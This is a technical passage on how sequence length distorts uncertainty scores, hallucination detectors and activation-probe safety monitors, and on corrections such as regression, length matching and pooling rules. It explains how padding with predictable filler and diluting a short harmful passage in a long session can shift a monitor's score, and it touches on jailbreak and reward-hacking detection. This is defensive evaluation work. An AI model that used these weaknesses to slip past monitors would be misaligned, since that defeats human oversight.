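| Gain in AUROC over length alone | 0.05 | 0 |

Length alone outperforms both scores, so the length baseline can't tell them apart and only shows that the other tests are needed. The correlation with length has to be computed within each class. Over all cases together, even score A has a correlation of 0.15 with length, because both are higher for positives.

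Regressing out length lowers score A's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.65, even though A doesn't depend on length, because the fitted line subtracts part of the difference between the classes as if it were due to length. Regression can also remove too little, since a straight line leaves the curved part of any length effect in the residual.

### An audit of windowed confidence

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, ran several of these tests on DeepConf, a published method for improving majority votes. The user samples several chains of reasoning for the same problem and takes the most common answer. DeepConf discards the chains with the lowest confidence before the vote. It computes a confidence for each token from the 20 most probable candidates at that position:

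c = −(1/20) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₂₀)

When the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token, the other 19 candidates have tiny probabilities and c is high. DeepConf averages c over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average as the chain's score.

Mallappa sampled 16 chains per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 school word problems from GSM8K. The AUROC compares correct and incorrect chains for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't contribute to it. It also excludes chains that hit the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer.

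| | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of length alone, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| AUROC of the confidence score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| AUROC of the confidence score, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |
| Correlation of the confidence score with length | −0.53 | −0.75 |

On MATH500, length beat the confidence score by 0.130, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.257. On GSM8K, the two were about equal. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of chain length, then fitted a single slope across all problems. The rest of the score was at chance on both benchmarks.

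The correlations in the table mix correct and incorrect chains. Among correct MATH500 chains, the score's correlation with length was still −0.50, so the score behaves much more like score B than score A. The correlation for the mean of c was only −0.08, which suggests that the length effect comes from taking the minimum. On GSM8K, three quarters of the answered chains were shorter than one window, so their score was the mean of c. The mean also fell with length on that dataset.

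Only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both correct and incorrect chains. The interval around 0.486 runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so a modest signal could remain, especially since regression can remove some genuine signal. The GSM8K interval is narrower, from 0.463 to 0.575, and leaves less room for a remaining signal.

One other feature, how rapidly confidence fluctuates from token to token, kept a little signal. The fluctuation was slightly faster in incorrect chains, and a score based on it had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks after length was removed. Adding this score to length gave no higher AUROC than length alone, so a score can keep some signal in the regression test and still add nothing to a token count.

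None of the scores reliably improved the vote when used as a filter. On MATH500, the filtered votes were between 89.0% and 92.0% accurate, compared with 92.0% for the full vote. Sampling fewer chains worked at least as well there as stopping chains early to save computation. The DeepConf paper reported gains with much larger models and harder problems, which this audit didn't cover.

A score summed over tokens can pass the regression test. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) applies the test to a log-likelihood ratio summed over an answer's tokens. For single answers, removing the effect of length changed the AUROC by at most 0.01 in every comparison but one, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

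### Why the minimum falls in longer chains

A longer chain has more windows, so one of them is more likely to have a low average. If tokens were independent, this would hardly matter, because averaging 2,048 of them divides the standard deviation by about 45 and leaves all the window averages nearly equal.

Confidence drifts slowly, though. Mallappa measured its power spectrum, which divides the variance of a signal among slow and fast fluctuations. Power fell roughly as frequency^−0.75, so most of the variance was in slow changes, which a moving average keeps. As a chain gets longer, confidence has more time to drift to a new low.

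To separate the effect of length from differences between chains, Mallappa took chains of at least 6,144 tokens and computed the score on the first 2,048 tokens, then on longer prefixes of the same chains. By 6,144 tokens, the lowest average had fallen by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Mallappa then repeated the measurement on two altered copies of each signal.

Shuffling the tokens in the first copy kept every confidence value but destroyed the drift, and the fall shrank to 0.15. The values alone therefore can't explain the effect.

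For the other copy, Mallappa split the signal into waves of different frequencies, then shifted each wave by a random amount without changing its strength. This phase randomisation preserves the amount of slow drift but scrambles the timing of events, so a loss of confidence at a particular step of the reasoning would disappear. The lowest average still fell, by 1.10 on MATH500 and 0.75 on GSM8K. Drift alone can therefore produce a fall at least as large as the real one. The real signal fell less than its spectrum predicts, so random drift isn't a complete description of it.

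These controls need no labels, so the developer of a monitor that takes the highest or lowest windowed average could run them on ordinary traffic before collecting any positive cases.

### Comparing sequences of similar length

With more data, an evaluator can compare sequences of similar length directly and avoid the choice of a regression line. Braun and colleagues divided the answers of three larger reasoning models into ten length bins for each model and benchmark. Averaged over four benchmarks, the results were:

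| Score | How it combines tokens | AUROC | AUROC inside bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Count | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | Sum | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Maximum entropy | Maximum | 0.677 | 0.627 |
| Mean surprisal | Mean | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| Mean of DeepConf's token confidence | Mean | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| U-Lens | Mean, times a reading at the end of the reasoning | 0.711 | 0.693 |

TokUR measures how much a model's predictions change under small random changes to its weights. U-Lens is Braun and colleagues' own method. TokUR comes second without bins, barely ahead of length, but with bins it falls behind simple averages that need no extra passes through the model. The sum lost the most from binning, followed by the maximum. The means in the table lost less than two points, although Self-Certainty, another averaged score, lost 4.4.

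Mean confidence did well in Braun and colleagues' test, but Mallappa found it no better than chance once length was removed. Model size may explain some of the difference. The tests also differ in what they compare. Braun and colleagues compare answers to different questions, so a score can do well by being lower on hard questions. Mallappa compares chains for the same question, where question difficulty can't help tell them apart. An evaluator should choose the comparison that matches the use, such as flagging doubtful answers or choosing among several answers to the same question.

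Bins always leave some variation in length, so it makes sense to rerun the length-only baseline within them to check whether they are narrow enough. Length alone still had an AUROC of 0.524 inside the ten bins.

Detectors of harmful or unwanted input can fail the same test. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) examined scores computed from a language model's internal states to detect spam, toxic messages and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). Saghir drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each length bin and computed one AUROC over all of them. For a score called Input-D²H, matching lengths this way lowered the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreaks.

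Another score, Input-TV, rose from 0.528 to 0.805 on spam, so length can hide a real signal as well as create a false one. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) works out when length hides the signal in a summed score. The sum is the mean surprisal multiplied by the number of tokens. If correct answers have a mean surprisal 20% lower than wrong ones but are 50% longer, their sum is typically 20% higher, and the summed score ranks the two classes backwards. Even if the average length is the same in both classes, variation in length adds noise to the sum and lowers the AUROC, provided length and mean surprisal are independent within each class.

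Matching on length also changes which texts the evaluator studies. For one of Saghir's scores, matching kept only 30% of the spam data. The result applies to lengths found in both spam and normal messages, and the discarded texts may differ from the rest in more than length.

### What a score adds to length

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, scored the uncertainty of systems in which several language models discuss a question over a few rounds. They took the summed log-probability of each response, adjusted it for the confidence of the other models' responses, and averaged over the whole discussion. Because the sums grow with length, the researchers checked whether the score mostly measured how much the models wrote.

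They used 20 settings (two discussion formats, two language models and five benchmarks), with 200 questions in each:

| Score | AUROC | AUROC inside length quartiles | Gain over length | Settings with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.663 | 0.560 | – | – |
| Sequence probability of the final response | 0.621 | 0.584 | 0.018 | 5 |
| Perplexity of the final response | 0.560 | 0.579 | 0.019 | 5 |
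| Predictive entropy | 0.617 | 0.611 | 0.041 | 12 |
| UMAS without the adjustment | 0.709 | 0.669 | 0.044 | 11 |
| UMAS | 0.745 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 14 |

Length alone scored higher than all three existing methods in the table. UMAS scored about 0.08 higher than length, but its score fell by 0.05, to 0.693, within length quartiles. The quartiles are fairly wide, and length alone still scored 0.560 within them, so some of UMAS's 0.693 probably also comes from length.

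The gain over length is easier to interpret. Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression of correctness on length and then added each score to it. Adding UMAS raised the AUROC by 0.056 on average, though the gain wasn't significant in six of the 20 settings. UMAS also added 0.041 to a model that already included the sequence probability, the length of the final response and the length of the whole discussion. When they rebuilt UMAS from per-token log-probabilities, its AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.700. Together these results support a real signal of moderate size, with an additional effect from length.

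This test depends on how well the length-only model fits the relationship between length and error. If the chance of an error rises with length and then levels off, a plain logistic regression does not fit the leveling off, and a score that just follows the same curve will seem to add information beyond length. A more flexible function of length guards against this, as long as the evaluator measures the gain on held-out data.

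A score that adds no information beyond length can still be useful on its own if length is legitimate evidence of an error. The test only shows whether the evaluator needs the score or could use a token count instead.

### Adding filler to a fixed answer

The first five tests describe the sequences already in the data. Only an intervention shows how a score responds when length changes and everything else relevant stays fixed.

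Braun and colleagues padded the reasoning section with a count upwards from one. They tried about 100 lengths with Google's Gemma 4 and checked at each length that the model would still have given the fixed answer. They left out methods that sample new answers, because those would have broken this condition.

As the filler grew, sums rose and means moved towards the filler's per-token value. Suppose a ten-token answer has a total surprisal of 5 and each of 990 filler tokens adds 0.01. The sum rises from 5 to 14.9, making the answer look about three times as uncertain, while the mean falls from 0.5 to about 0.015, making it look almost certain.

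Mean surprisal's AUROC fell by only 1.6 points within length bins, but adding filler moved the mean almost all the way to the filler's own value. These results are consistent because the natural reasoning in the benchmarks contained no long stretches of counting, so dilution had little effect on the ranking there. Good performance within length bins is therefore weak evidence of good performance on deliberately padded text, and a safety monitor also needs to be tested with filler.

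Counting is an extreme filler because almost every token is predictable. Filler closer to ordinary reasoning would lower the averages less. A score that is fairly stable under counting, such as U-Lens's reading at the end of the reasoning, may still change under another kind of filler.

### When the label shares the score's bias

Every AUROC in these tests depends on labels, and the rule that assigns them may itself favour certain lengths. Santilli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of labelling error. If the errors are unrelated to the score once the true label is known, the measured AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion for every score. Their formula simplifies to

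measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

where a is the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b is the share of those marked wrong that really are wrong. With a and b both at 90%, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. The numbers are too low but the order is right.

The other case is an error that correlates with the score. Take 100 short and 100 long answers, with half of each correct, so length carries no information. The labelling rule marks ten of the short wrong answers as correct and ten of the long correct answers as wrong:

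| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Really correct | 50 | 50 |
| Marked correct | 60 | 40 |
| Marked wrong | 40 | 60 |

Here too, a and b are both 90%. A score that calls long answers uncertain has a true AUROC of 0.50, but its measured AUROC is 0.60 (counting ties as half). A score with a true AUROC of 0.60 and no relation to length would have a measured AUROC of 0.58. The useless score ranks above the useful one, and more data wouldn't correct the order.

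Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by comparing eight uncertainty methods under seven ways of marking answers, using four question-answering datasets and four models of about seven billion parameters each. The ranking of the methods changed with the marking rule. Sequence probability and perplexity were among the methods whose relative performance varied most.

The human check used 150 questions from each of three datasets, with answers generated by one of the models and four human judgements per answer. Prompted language-model judges and AlignScore, a model trained to compare texts for factual consistency, agreed best with the human judgements. Several overlap and similarity measures agreed poorly, partly because the cut-off between correct and wrong answers that suited one dataset didn't suit another.

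They recommend language-model judges, but warn that a judge can share a bias with the score if the same model produces both. They also mention a word-overlap measure that doesn't depend on answer length, because it counts only how much of the reference the answer covers. This measure agreed less well with human judgments, and a model could exploit it by listing several answers.

When answers are numbers or option letters, exact matching avoids the problem, except for errors in extracting the answer from the text. Li and colleagues tested for such errors by regrading their short-answer benchmarks under seven definitions of correctness. UMAS ranked first under all seven, although its lead over the best existing method varied.

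For longer tasks, it is harder to find a label that doesn't depend on length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) marks open-ended medical answers against a list of criteria. It prompted two models for concise, default and detailed responses to the same cases, and both models' marks rose with length. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, but it may also be more complete, so some of the rise could be deserved.

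### Response length as a hallucination detector

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares detectors of hallucinations, here meaning factually wrong answers, with simple measures of length. The answers came from two small open models on three question-answering datasets. With a few example answers in the prompt and a language model as the judge, the average AUROCs were:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
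|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of several sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of lengths among sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Eigenscore measures how consistent the model's internal representations of the answers are. For each model, the better of the two sample-based length measures matched or beat Eigenscore and came within about 0.03 of the best detector in the table. No length measure came first for either model, and the length measure that did well for Llama did badly for Mistral.

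Eigenscore correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may largely measure length. The paper gives one correlation per model instead of one per class, so part of each correlation could arise the way score A's 0.15 did. Perplexity's correlation with length was 0.84 for Llama but −0.42 for Mistral, so a length check on one model can't replace a check on another.

Much of the apparent accuracy of some detectors came from the labels. For Mistral without example answers, perplexity's AUROC on one dataset was 0.852 with word-overlap labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. On the same dataset, repeating each answer's sentences four times, which adds no information, raised the AUROC under word-overlap labels from 0.852 to 0.964.

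In *The Illusion of Progress*, length stayed competitive under a language-model judge, whereas in Santilli and colleagues' tests it came last under such judges. The two studies used different models and prompts. *The Illusion of Progress* also counts refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is probably longer than a short factual answer. If so, some of the hallucinations that length detected were refusals. An evaluator could check this by leaving the refusals out.

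## Removing the length effect and keeping the signal

When a score changes with length, its developer first has to decide whether to remove the effect. Length sometimes predicts the property the score is meant to detect, and removing the effect then discards evidence.

### The dispute over length as evidence

The strongest argument for keeping length comes from reasoning models, which write out a trace of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) used the number of tokens in the trace as a confidence score, counting shorter traces as more confident. They tested six models on ten datasets and compared length with verbalized confidence, where the model is prompted to state how sure it is. Averaged over datasets and prompts, the two AUROCs differed by at most about 0.03 for every model. Length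 doesn't require a special prompt or access to token probabilities.

The two signals also complement each other. Devic and colleagues rescaled both to the same mean and variance and added them. For the four larger models, the sum did best in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset.

Devic and colleagues considered two explanations that would make the result less useful. The first was that length only reflects how hard a question is, but among maths questions that GPT-4o had rated equally difficult, length still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The second was GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for training reasoning models. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, which encourages the model to make its wrong answers longer. They trained a small model with and without this division. Length's average AUROC rose from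 0.558 before training to 0.585 with the division and 0.591 without it, so the gain, though small, doesn't depend on the division.

Devic and colleagues think length is a useful signal mainly because longer traces contain more "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "alternatively" at which the model is very uncertain what comes next. For one model, a count of the 50 most uncertain tokens had an average AUROC of 0.738, against 0.728 for length. Combining the count with length raised the average only to 0.739.

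*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, from September 2026, disputes that reasoning training creates the signal and attributes the disagreement to answer format. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths, but 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, which resemble much of Devic and colleagues' data. Format can't be the whole explanation, because Devic and colleagues compared models on the same questions before and after training. Both results could hold if training makes traces vary in length on questions that an ordinary model answers briefly.

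The September paper also reverses the explanation about forking tokens. For one model, a count of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after regressing out length. The paper concludes that such counts are really measuring length. But when two measures are nearly interchangeable, regressing either one on the other removes most of its signal, so this test can't show which of them the signal comes from. Dividing the count by length instead left an AUROC of 0.611, though the number of hedges per token may also vary with length.

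The results on new benchmarks matter more to a developer. Length lost more accuracy there than any other signal, while sequence log-probability improved for six of the eight models. Length's losses were uneven, and it reached its highest AUROC, 0.965, on one of the new maths benchmarks, so the multiple-choice benchmarks probably account for most of the loss. Anyone who keeps length as evidence should retest it on each kind of task.

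In a monitor, length also stops being evidence once a writer chooses it to avoid a flag. Even without an adversary, the relationship between length and the behaviour being detected can break, for example when a developer retrains a model to write shorter traces. It seems reasonable to keep using length to choose which maths answers to recheck, but to leave it out of a score that someone is trying to evade.

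### Subtracting the length trend

UNCERTAINTY-LINE, the method of Vashurin and colleagues, removes the average effect of length from a finished score:

1. Collect a set of outputs with their lengths L and uncertainty scores u. No labels are needed.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, αL + β.
3. For each new output, subtract the prediction from the score and keep the remainder, called the residual.
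4. If quality depends on length, fit a second line to labelled examples, δL + γ, which predicts quality. Subtract this prediction too, because high quality should mean low uncertainty.

Suppose the first line is 0.2L + 2, and two outputs have these scores:

| | Short output | Long output |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 50 | 120 |
| Score | 14 | 23 |
| Score predicted from length | 12 | 26 |
| Residual | +2 | −3 |

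The long output has the higher raw score, but it is less uncertain than usual for its length, while the short one is more uncertain than usual. Subtracting the length trend therefore reverses their order.

Dividing by length gives the same order here (0.28 and 0.19 per token), but it isn't equivalent to taking the residual. Because the fitted line has a constant of 2, an ordinary output averages 0.2 + 2/L per token, which is 0.40 at 10 tokens and 0.22 at 120. Division therefore makes ordinary short outputs look uncertain. For example, a 10-token output with a score of 3.5 looks more uncertain per token than a 120-token output with a score of 30 (0.35 against 0.25), but the short output's residual is −0.5 and the long one's is +4.

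In practice, dividing a score by length can leave a stronger length trend than the original score had. Vashurin and colleagues measured the slope of uncertainty against length, in normalised units, when Llama 3.1 8B summarised news articles. The slope was 0.14 for sequence probability, −0.26 for perplexity and −0.28 for mean token entropy.

In step 4, the developer has to be careful to put quality and uncertainty on comparable scales before combining them, because their relative scale can change which output ranks as more doubtful. In the example, suppose that quality falls by 0.03 per token. Ignoring the constant, the residuals of +2 and −3 become +3.5 and +0.6, and the short output is still the more doubtful one. If quality falls by 0.08 per token, they become +6.0 and +6.6, and the long output is again the more doubtful one.

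The second line also reflects any bias in the quality labels. If the labels favour short answers for reasons unrelated to quality, step 4 adds that preference to the score. Santilli and colleagues warn that features less obvious than length can cause the same problem, such as a writing style that affects both a model's stated confidence and a language-model judge.

### What the correction gained

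Vashurin and colleagues tested the correction with the prediction rejection ratio that Malinin and Gales used for speech, but on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 instead of 100%. They used the first three steps for translation and all four for maths problems and summaries. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The translation columns are averages over eight test sets, with quality measured by COMET, a trained metric.

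| Score | Translation, raw | Translation, corrected | Maths, raw | Maths, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Similarity of sampled outputs | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The per-token averages gained about as much on translation as the sum did, even though dividing by length was supposed to have corrected them already. Some individual gains were much larger than the average, such as on Finnish–English, where correcting the sequence probability raised its ratio from 0.19 to 0.47. The similarity of sampled outputs usually had a weaker length trend, so there was less to correct. On summaries, each score gained between 0.01 and 0.03 on average.

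The maths results have a different explanation. Longer answers to these problems are more often wrong, so uncertainty should rise with length. Sequence-probability uncertainty already did, and it gained almost nothing from the correction. Perplexity and mean entropy fell with length, and the correction reversed that trend. Much of their gain therefore probably came from adding length to the score as evidence, which a monitor's developer may want to avoid.

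### One correction for every sequence

The same additive correction appears in biology. Proteins are chains of amino acids, or residues, and a language model can learn which chains are plausible. In *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model*, Truong and Bepler (2025) predict whether a mutation damages a protein by comparing the log-probabilities of the mutated and original chains. If the mutation inserts or deletes residues, the two chains differ in length and the shorter one has an advantage. Truong and Bepler think the likely cause is a poorly calibrated stop token, which also contributed to the problem in translation.

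On a random sample of protein families, the log-probability fell by about 1.96 per residue, and length explained about 75% of its variance. The correction therefore adds 1.96 for every residue, so a sequence with three inserted residues gains 5.88 relative to the original. This is the word reward from machine translation, with its size set by regression.

The correction improved predictions of laboratory measurements, for which the best value was 2.1. On a benchmark of mutations that cause disease, it slightly reduced accuracy, and the best value was between 0.90 and 1.20. One possible reason is that the regression compares different proteins while the task compares versions of the same protein, and an extra residue may have a different effect in each comparison. Truong and Bepler suggest that a better correction might depend on the protein family. They kept the correction for both benchmarks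 because the best value was above zero in each.

Division by length has a similar problem in multiple-choice questions. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, gave models a photograph and four descriptions to choose from. The models tended to choose longer descriptions, so the researchers wrote one set of questions with a short correct option and three long wrong ones, and another set with the lengths reversed. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on bird photographs was:

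| Scoring | Correct option shorter (%) | Correct option longer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26.6 | 93.4 |
| Divided by length to the power 0.1 | 30.5 | 92.2 |
| Divided by length | 41.9 | 85.8 |
| Option's own log-probability subtracted | 46.5 | 74.5 |

The last method subtracts the option's log-probability without the photograph. Every correction helped when the correct option was short and hurt when it was long. Division by length gained an average of 3.9 points over the two sets, and subtraction gained 0.5.

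The direction of the change is odd. Log-probabilities are negative, so dividing by a larger length brings them closer to zero, and Atabuzzaman and colleagues' formula should favour longer options. The result may depend on a detail of how they computed the scores, so the direction may differ elsewhere.

The trade-off arises because a fixed correction can't distinguish a long option that is right from one that is just long. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also tried a rule that sometimes replaced the model's answer with one read from its early layers, where the preference for length was weak. The rule raised accuracy from 26.6% to 45.5% on the set of questions where the correct option was short, but lowered it from 93.4% to 24.7% on the set where it was long. Accuracy improved on both sets only when the researchers specified which set each question came from, which nobody would know in real use.

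The length effect also grew when the researchers blurred the photographs. The gap between the two sets widened from 66.8 to 72.0 percentage points, so a correction tuned on clear photographs would be somewhat too weak for blurred ones.

### How regression on length fails

When one class has longer conversations, regression can remove far more of a real signal than it removed from score A in the length tests. Suppose harmful conversations average 300 tokens and harmless ones 100, with a standard deviation of 100 in each class. A monitor scores harmful conversations 10 points higher on average, and its score doesn't depend on length within either class. With equal numbers of each class, the fitted line rises by 0.025 points per token because the longer conversations are mostly harmful. Removing this trend cuts the average difference between the classes by 5 points, half of the real signal.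 If scores and lengths are normally distributed within each class and the score has a standard deviation of 5, its AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.74.

The developer can avoid this by fitting the line only to harmless conversations, which are usually plentiful. In the example, that line is flat and the full 10 points remain. The developer can also include the label in the regression and subtract only the part of the prediction that comes from length. Both options need labels, or at least a sample that is almost entirely harmless, whereas the first three steps of UNCERTAINTY-LINE need no labels.

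A straight line also fails if the trend is curved. The per-token average in the earlier example, 0.2 + 2/L, falls steeply at first and then levels off. A straight line through its values at 10 and 200 tokens would predict 0.36 at 50 tokens, where the ordinary value is 0.24, so ordinary outputs of that length would look unusually confident.

A more flexible curve can work less well than a straight line. Vashurin and colleagues repeated their translation tests with quadratic and cubic fits. For mean token entropy, the average ratio was 0.44 without correction, 0.55 with a straight line, 0.48 with a quadratic and 0.55 with a cubic. The quadratic may have done worse here because a parabola fitted to a curve that falls and then levels off has to turn upwards again at long lengths. For the sequence probability, the quadratic did slightly better than the straight line (0.49 against 0.46). The developer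 should compare the fits on outputs not used for fitting, and plot the average residual at each length.

A perfect fit makes the average residual the same at every length, but the spread can still differ. In the example from the first section, the sum's standard deviation was 10 at 25 tokens and 40 at 400. A threshold of 40 on the residual is four standard deviations above average for the short text and one for the long. If the scores follow a normal curve, the false-positive rate is about 0.003% for the short text and 16% for the long one. Dividing each residual by the standard deviation expected at its length would correct this, as would length-specific thresholds.

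Correcting for length is riskier still when outputs are longer than any in the fitting data. Suppose the developer fits the line 0.2L + 2 to outputs of up to 200 tokens, but after that each token adds only 0.15 to the score because the model has more context. At 2,000 tokens the line predicts 402, while an ordinary output scores about 312. Its residual is −90, so the monitor would treat it as extremely confident. Vashurin and colleagues caution that a linear fit may be inadequate for dialogue and multi-step reasoning.

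Padding can cause the same error inside the fitted range. The line rises by the usual 0.2 for each extra token, so adding 100 very predictable tokens that contribute only 0.01 each would lower the residual by 19. Subtracting the trend makes scores comparable among ordinary texts, but a writer can still influence the result through length.

The line also has to match the model and the task. In Vashurin and colleagues' translation tests, the normalised slope for sequence probability ranged from 0.20 to 0.63 across models and test sets. Reusing an old line after changing the model could leave much of the trend in place or subtract too much.

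### Length-matched training data

A developer training a classifier can instead balance the lengths of the two classes beforehand, so that length no longer predicts the label. This requires no assumption about the shape of the trend. Ozaman did something similar by adding shortened human passages to the Kazakh detector's training data.

Matching requires retraining and can discard a lot of data, as it did in Saghir's evaluation. It also doesn't help with a score such as summed log-probability, which has no classifier to retrain and grows in magnitude with length because each token adds a term. Regression takes less work in these cases, and the developer can refit the line whenever the traffic changes.

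Matching responses on something other than length may not remove length as a cue. Braun and colleagues tested a detector of reward hacking, in which a model games the way its answer will be scored. They paired each hacked response with a genuine response to the same task, but length alone still separated hacked from genuine responses with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.61. Their detector reached 0.91 to 0.97 on unseen types of hacking, so length can't account for most of its accuracy.

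A classifier trained on classes matched for length is unlikely to learn to rely on length. It can still miss a short harmful passage in a long text, because matching the lengths in the training data doesn't change the pooling rule.

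## Combining token scores when a monitor reads a long session

A monitor that reads long sessions often looks for something short, such as one harmful request in a day of ordinary programming. Many monitors use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes for each token. The probe scores every token, and the rule for combining these scores, called the pooling rule, determines how much a few high scores count in a long session.

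### Twenty tokens in a long session

Averaging token scores dilutes a short harmful passage in a long session. If the passage's 20 tokens each score 5 and all other tokens score 0, the mean is 0.5 in a session of 200 tokens and 0.005 in a session of 20,000.

Lowering the threshold for long sessions only partly corrects for this dilution. If every token's score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.07 at 200 tokens and 0.007 at 20,000. The signal shrinks a hundredfold but the noise only tenfold, so the passage raises the mean by 7 of these standard deviations in the short session and by 0.7 in the long one.

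The maximum stays at 5 at both lengths, but harmless tokens sometimes score 5 too. If one in 100,000 does, the false-positive rate, 1 − (1−p)^n, is 0.2% for sessions of 200 tokens, 18% for sessions of 20,000, and nearly 100% for sessions of a million.

A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. With a window of 20 tokens, the harmful passage still scores 5, while a single stray token scores 0.25.

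In 2023, developers of prompt filters tried similar remedies to catch jailbreaks that contained strings of gibberish, which have high perplexity. Some filters gave a classifier the prompt's perplexity and token count, while others computed perplexity in windows and flagged the prompt if any window's perplexity was too high.

### The pooling rules in use

The table applies common pooling rules to the same example, with the harmful passage in the middle of the session. The last column shows a harmless session of 20,000 tokens in which one stray token scores 5.

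| Pooling rule | Harmful, 200 tokens | Harmful, 20,000 tokens | Harmless, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rolling mean of 20 tokens, then maximum | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Exponential average (α = 0.1), then maximum | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Softmax weighting | 4.7 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

The last-token rule can do better than it does here. A model's activations at the end of a session can contain information about what came earlier, so a real probe's final score needn't be zero.

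The exponential average updates a single number E at each token with score s:

E ← αs + (1 − α)E

A larger α makes the average respond faster and smooth less. With α = 0.5, the stray token would score 2.5 instead of 0.5.

Softmax weighting averages the scores with weights proportional to e^score, and a temperature setting can make the weights more or less even. Each harmful token gets about 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. This is enough for the harmful tokens to dominate the average when there are 180 ordinary tokens but not when there are 19,980, so dilution still occurs, but more slowly.

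Attention weighting uses one learned function for the weights and another for the values it averages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives an update rule that lets a monitor compute this average as tokens arrive:

A ← A + (w / Z)(v − A)

Here w is the new token's weight, v is its value and Z is the total of all weights so far, including w. Because Z only grows, later tokens move the average less than earlier tokens of the same weight. In an exponential average, the newest token always has the same share of the total weight.

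A probe with a recurrent state keeps a fixed-size memory, updates it at each token and computes the score from it. Training determines what the memory retains, so we can't predict its score from the example.

Changing the pooling rule can help even if the training stays the same. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on mean activations to detect attempts to get information about biological weapons. They observed that these probes do worse on long inputs because averaging dilutes the signal from the dangerous part. They kept the training but, at inference, scored each token separately, took an exponential moving average of the scores with α = 0.5, and used its maximum. The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which cost about 0.6% as much to run as the monitored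 model. The exponential version performed between classifiers that cost 2% and 9% as much.

The best rule also depends on how the evidence is spread across the tokens. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, probably because how high the stakes are depends on the whole conversation. The maximum and the highest rolling mean came close only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have determined the label.

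*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that the maximum beat the mean for detecting hallucinations in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, with average gains of 1.5 to 2.1 points of AUROC on question answering. The method took the maximum of each internal feature before classification, not of finished token scores.

Averaging can also add a length effect and nothing else. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), probes judged whether claims were true, and mean pooling differed from using the final token only in dividing by the claim's length. Removing the division raised AUROC by 0.022 for one type of probe and left it unchanged for another. The gain was largest on a dataset with long claims and absent on one with short claims.

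### Training for a verdict at every token

A monitor that can interrupt a model has to classify text while the model is still writing, but the training label often covers the whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless passage and only one later turns harmful, a loss that weights all tokens equally pushes the predicted probability of harm in that passage towards 50%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) avoids this by weighting each token's loss by e^z, where z is the token's smoothed score. A token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large effect.

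One monitor smooths its token scores with a rolling mean over 16 tokens during training, because otherwise a single stray token could flag a whole exchange. In use, it switches to an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

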